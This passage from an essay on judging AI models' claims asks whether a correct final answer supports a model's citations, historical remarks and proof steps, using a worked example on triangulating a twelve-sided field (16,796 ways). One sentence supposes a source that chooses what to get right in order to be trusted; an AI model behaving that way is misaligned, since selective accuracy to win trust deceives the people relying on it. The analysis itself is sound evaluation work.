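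A model's record of correct answers could still support its background claims if models that get answers right were usually right about citations and history too. None of these studies measured that, but they found that success at one task can be a poor guide to success at a closely related one. For example, Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.5 and 91 per cent on maths problems that required only answers, but 49 and 94 per cent on a task that required formal proofs in logic. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.8-27B was much better than GLM-5.3 at predicting what programs would do but had fewer proofs accepted.

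A correct answer doesn't guarantee a concise proof either. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) compared only proofs that had passed checks for both completeness and a correct answer. Most of its quality measures, such as brevity, were only weakly related to accuracy. Solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary, so even a correct proof may contain many sentences that aren't needed to reach its conclusion.

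We can't use the novelty disputes to estimate how often background claims are wrong, because journalists report the failures. Checking a random sample of the same kind of claim would give an estimate. If a fifth of a model's citations were wrong, twenty chosen at random would all be right only about 1 per cent of the time. Twenty correct citations are therefore good evidence for the model's other citations, but not for its remarks about who was first. Even this evidence is unreliable if a source chooses what to get right in order to be trusted.

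### A field with twelve corners

Suppose someone asks a model how many ways there are to divide a twelve-sided field into triangles, using straight fences that run from corner to corner and never cross. None of the field's corners points inwards. The model answers 16,796, and a program that lists every possible division confirms the number. The model's answer includes five other claims:

1. Choose one side of the field. In any division, exactly one triangle has that side, and it separates the rest of the field into two smaller parts. So if T(n) is the number of divisions for n corners, T(n) = T(2)T(n − 1) + T(3)T(n − 2) + … + T(n − 1)T(2). Here T(2) is 1, because a part with two corners is just a line.
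2. The field is a regular polygon, with equal sides and equal angles.
3. The total should be even because every division has a mirror image, and it is.
4. Johann Segner published this rule in volume 7 of the St Petersburg Academy's *Novi Commentarii*.
5. Leonhard Euler was the first person to pose this problem, in 1751.

The rule in the first claim gives 1 for a polygon with three corners, 2 for four, 5 for five, 14 for six and 16,796 for twelve. If the model's answer depended on the rule, the correct answer supports the rule, because a wrong rule would be very unlikely to give the right five-digit number. But 16,796 is one of the Catalan numbers, a famous sequence, so the model might have remembered it. To find out, we could ask for the answer without any reasoning, or change the rule in the written working and see whether the number changes.

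Even if the model used the rule, the calculation needed it only for fields with up to twelve corners. The rule holds for any number of corners because every division has exactly one triangle on the chosen side. A reader who has checked this can accept the rule for larger fields without relying on the answer.

The correct count is no evidence for the second claim, that the field's sides are equal, whether or not the model used it. The count depends only on the weaker claim that no corner points inwards, which was part of the question. An irregular field with twelve corners, none pointing inwards, also has 16,796 divisions.

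If changing or deleting the third claim never changes the model's answer, the claim is a decorative step and earns no credit by dependence. Any credit by track record is irrelevant because the reader can show that the reasoning is wrong with the example of a regular field with five corners, which has five divisions, an odd number, because each is its own mirror image.

The count doesn't depend on the citation either. A track record could support the citation, but only if someone had checked other citations by the same model and found them reliable. Looking up the paper is a better check. Segner's paper exists and contains the rule, but the correct count was no reason to believe that.

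Part of the fifth claim is easy to check: Euler described the problem in a 1751 letter to Christian Goldbach, which anyone can look up. But neither the letter nor the number 16,796 can show that nobody had posed the problem earlier. The model's record on citations would be only weak support for that, because finding a paper is much easier than establishing that no earlier one exists.

The model might also supply a Lean proof that T(12) = 16,796, with T defined by the rule. The proof would certify the arithmetic, but it would be just as valid if the rule had nothing to do with dividing fields. To answer the original question, the code would also have to define a division into triangles and prove that T counts such divisions. Someone would then have to read the definition to check that it describes the right kind of fence.
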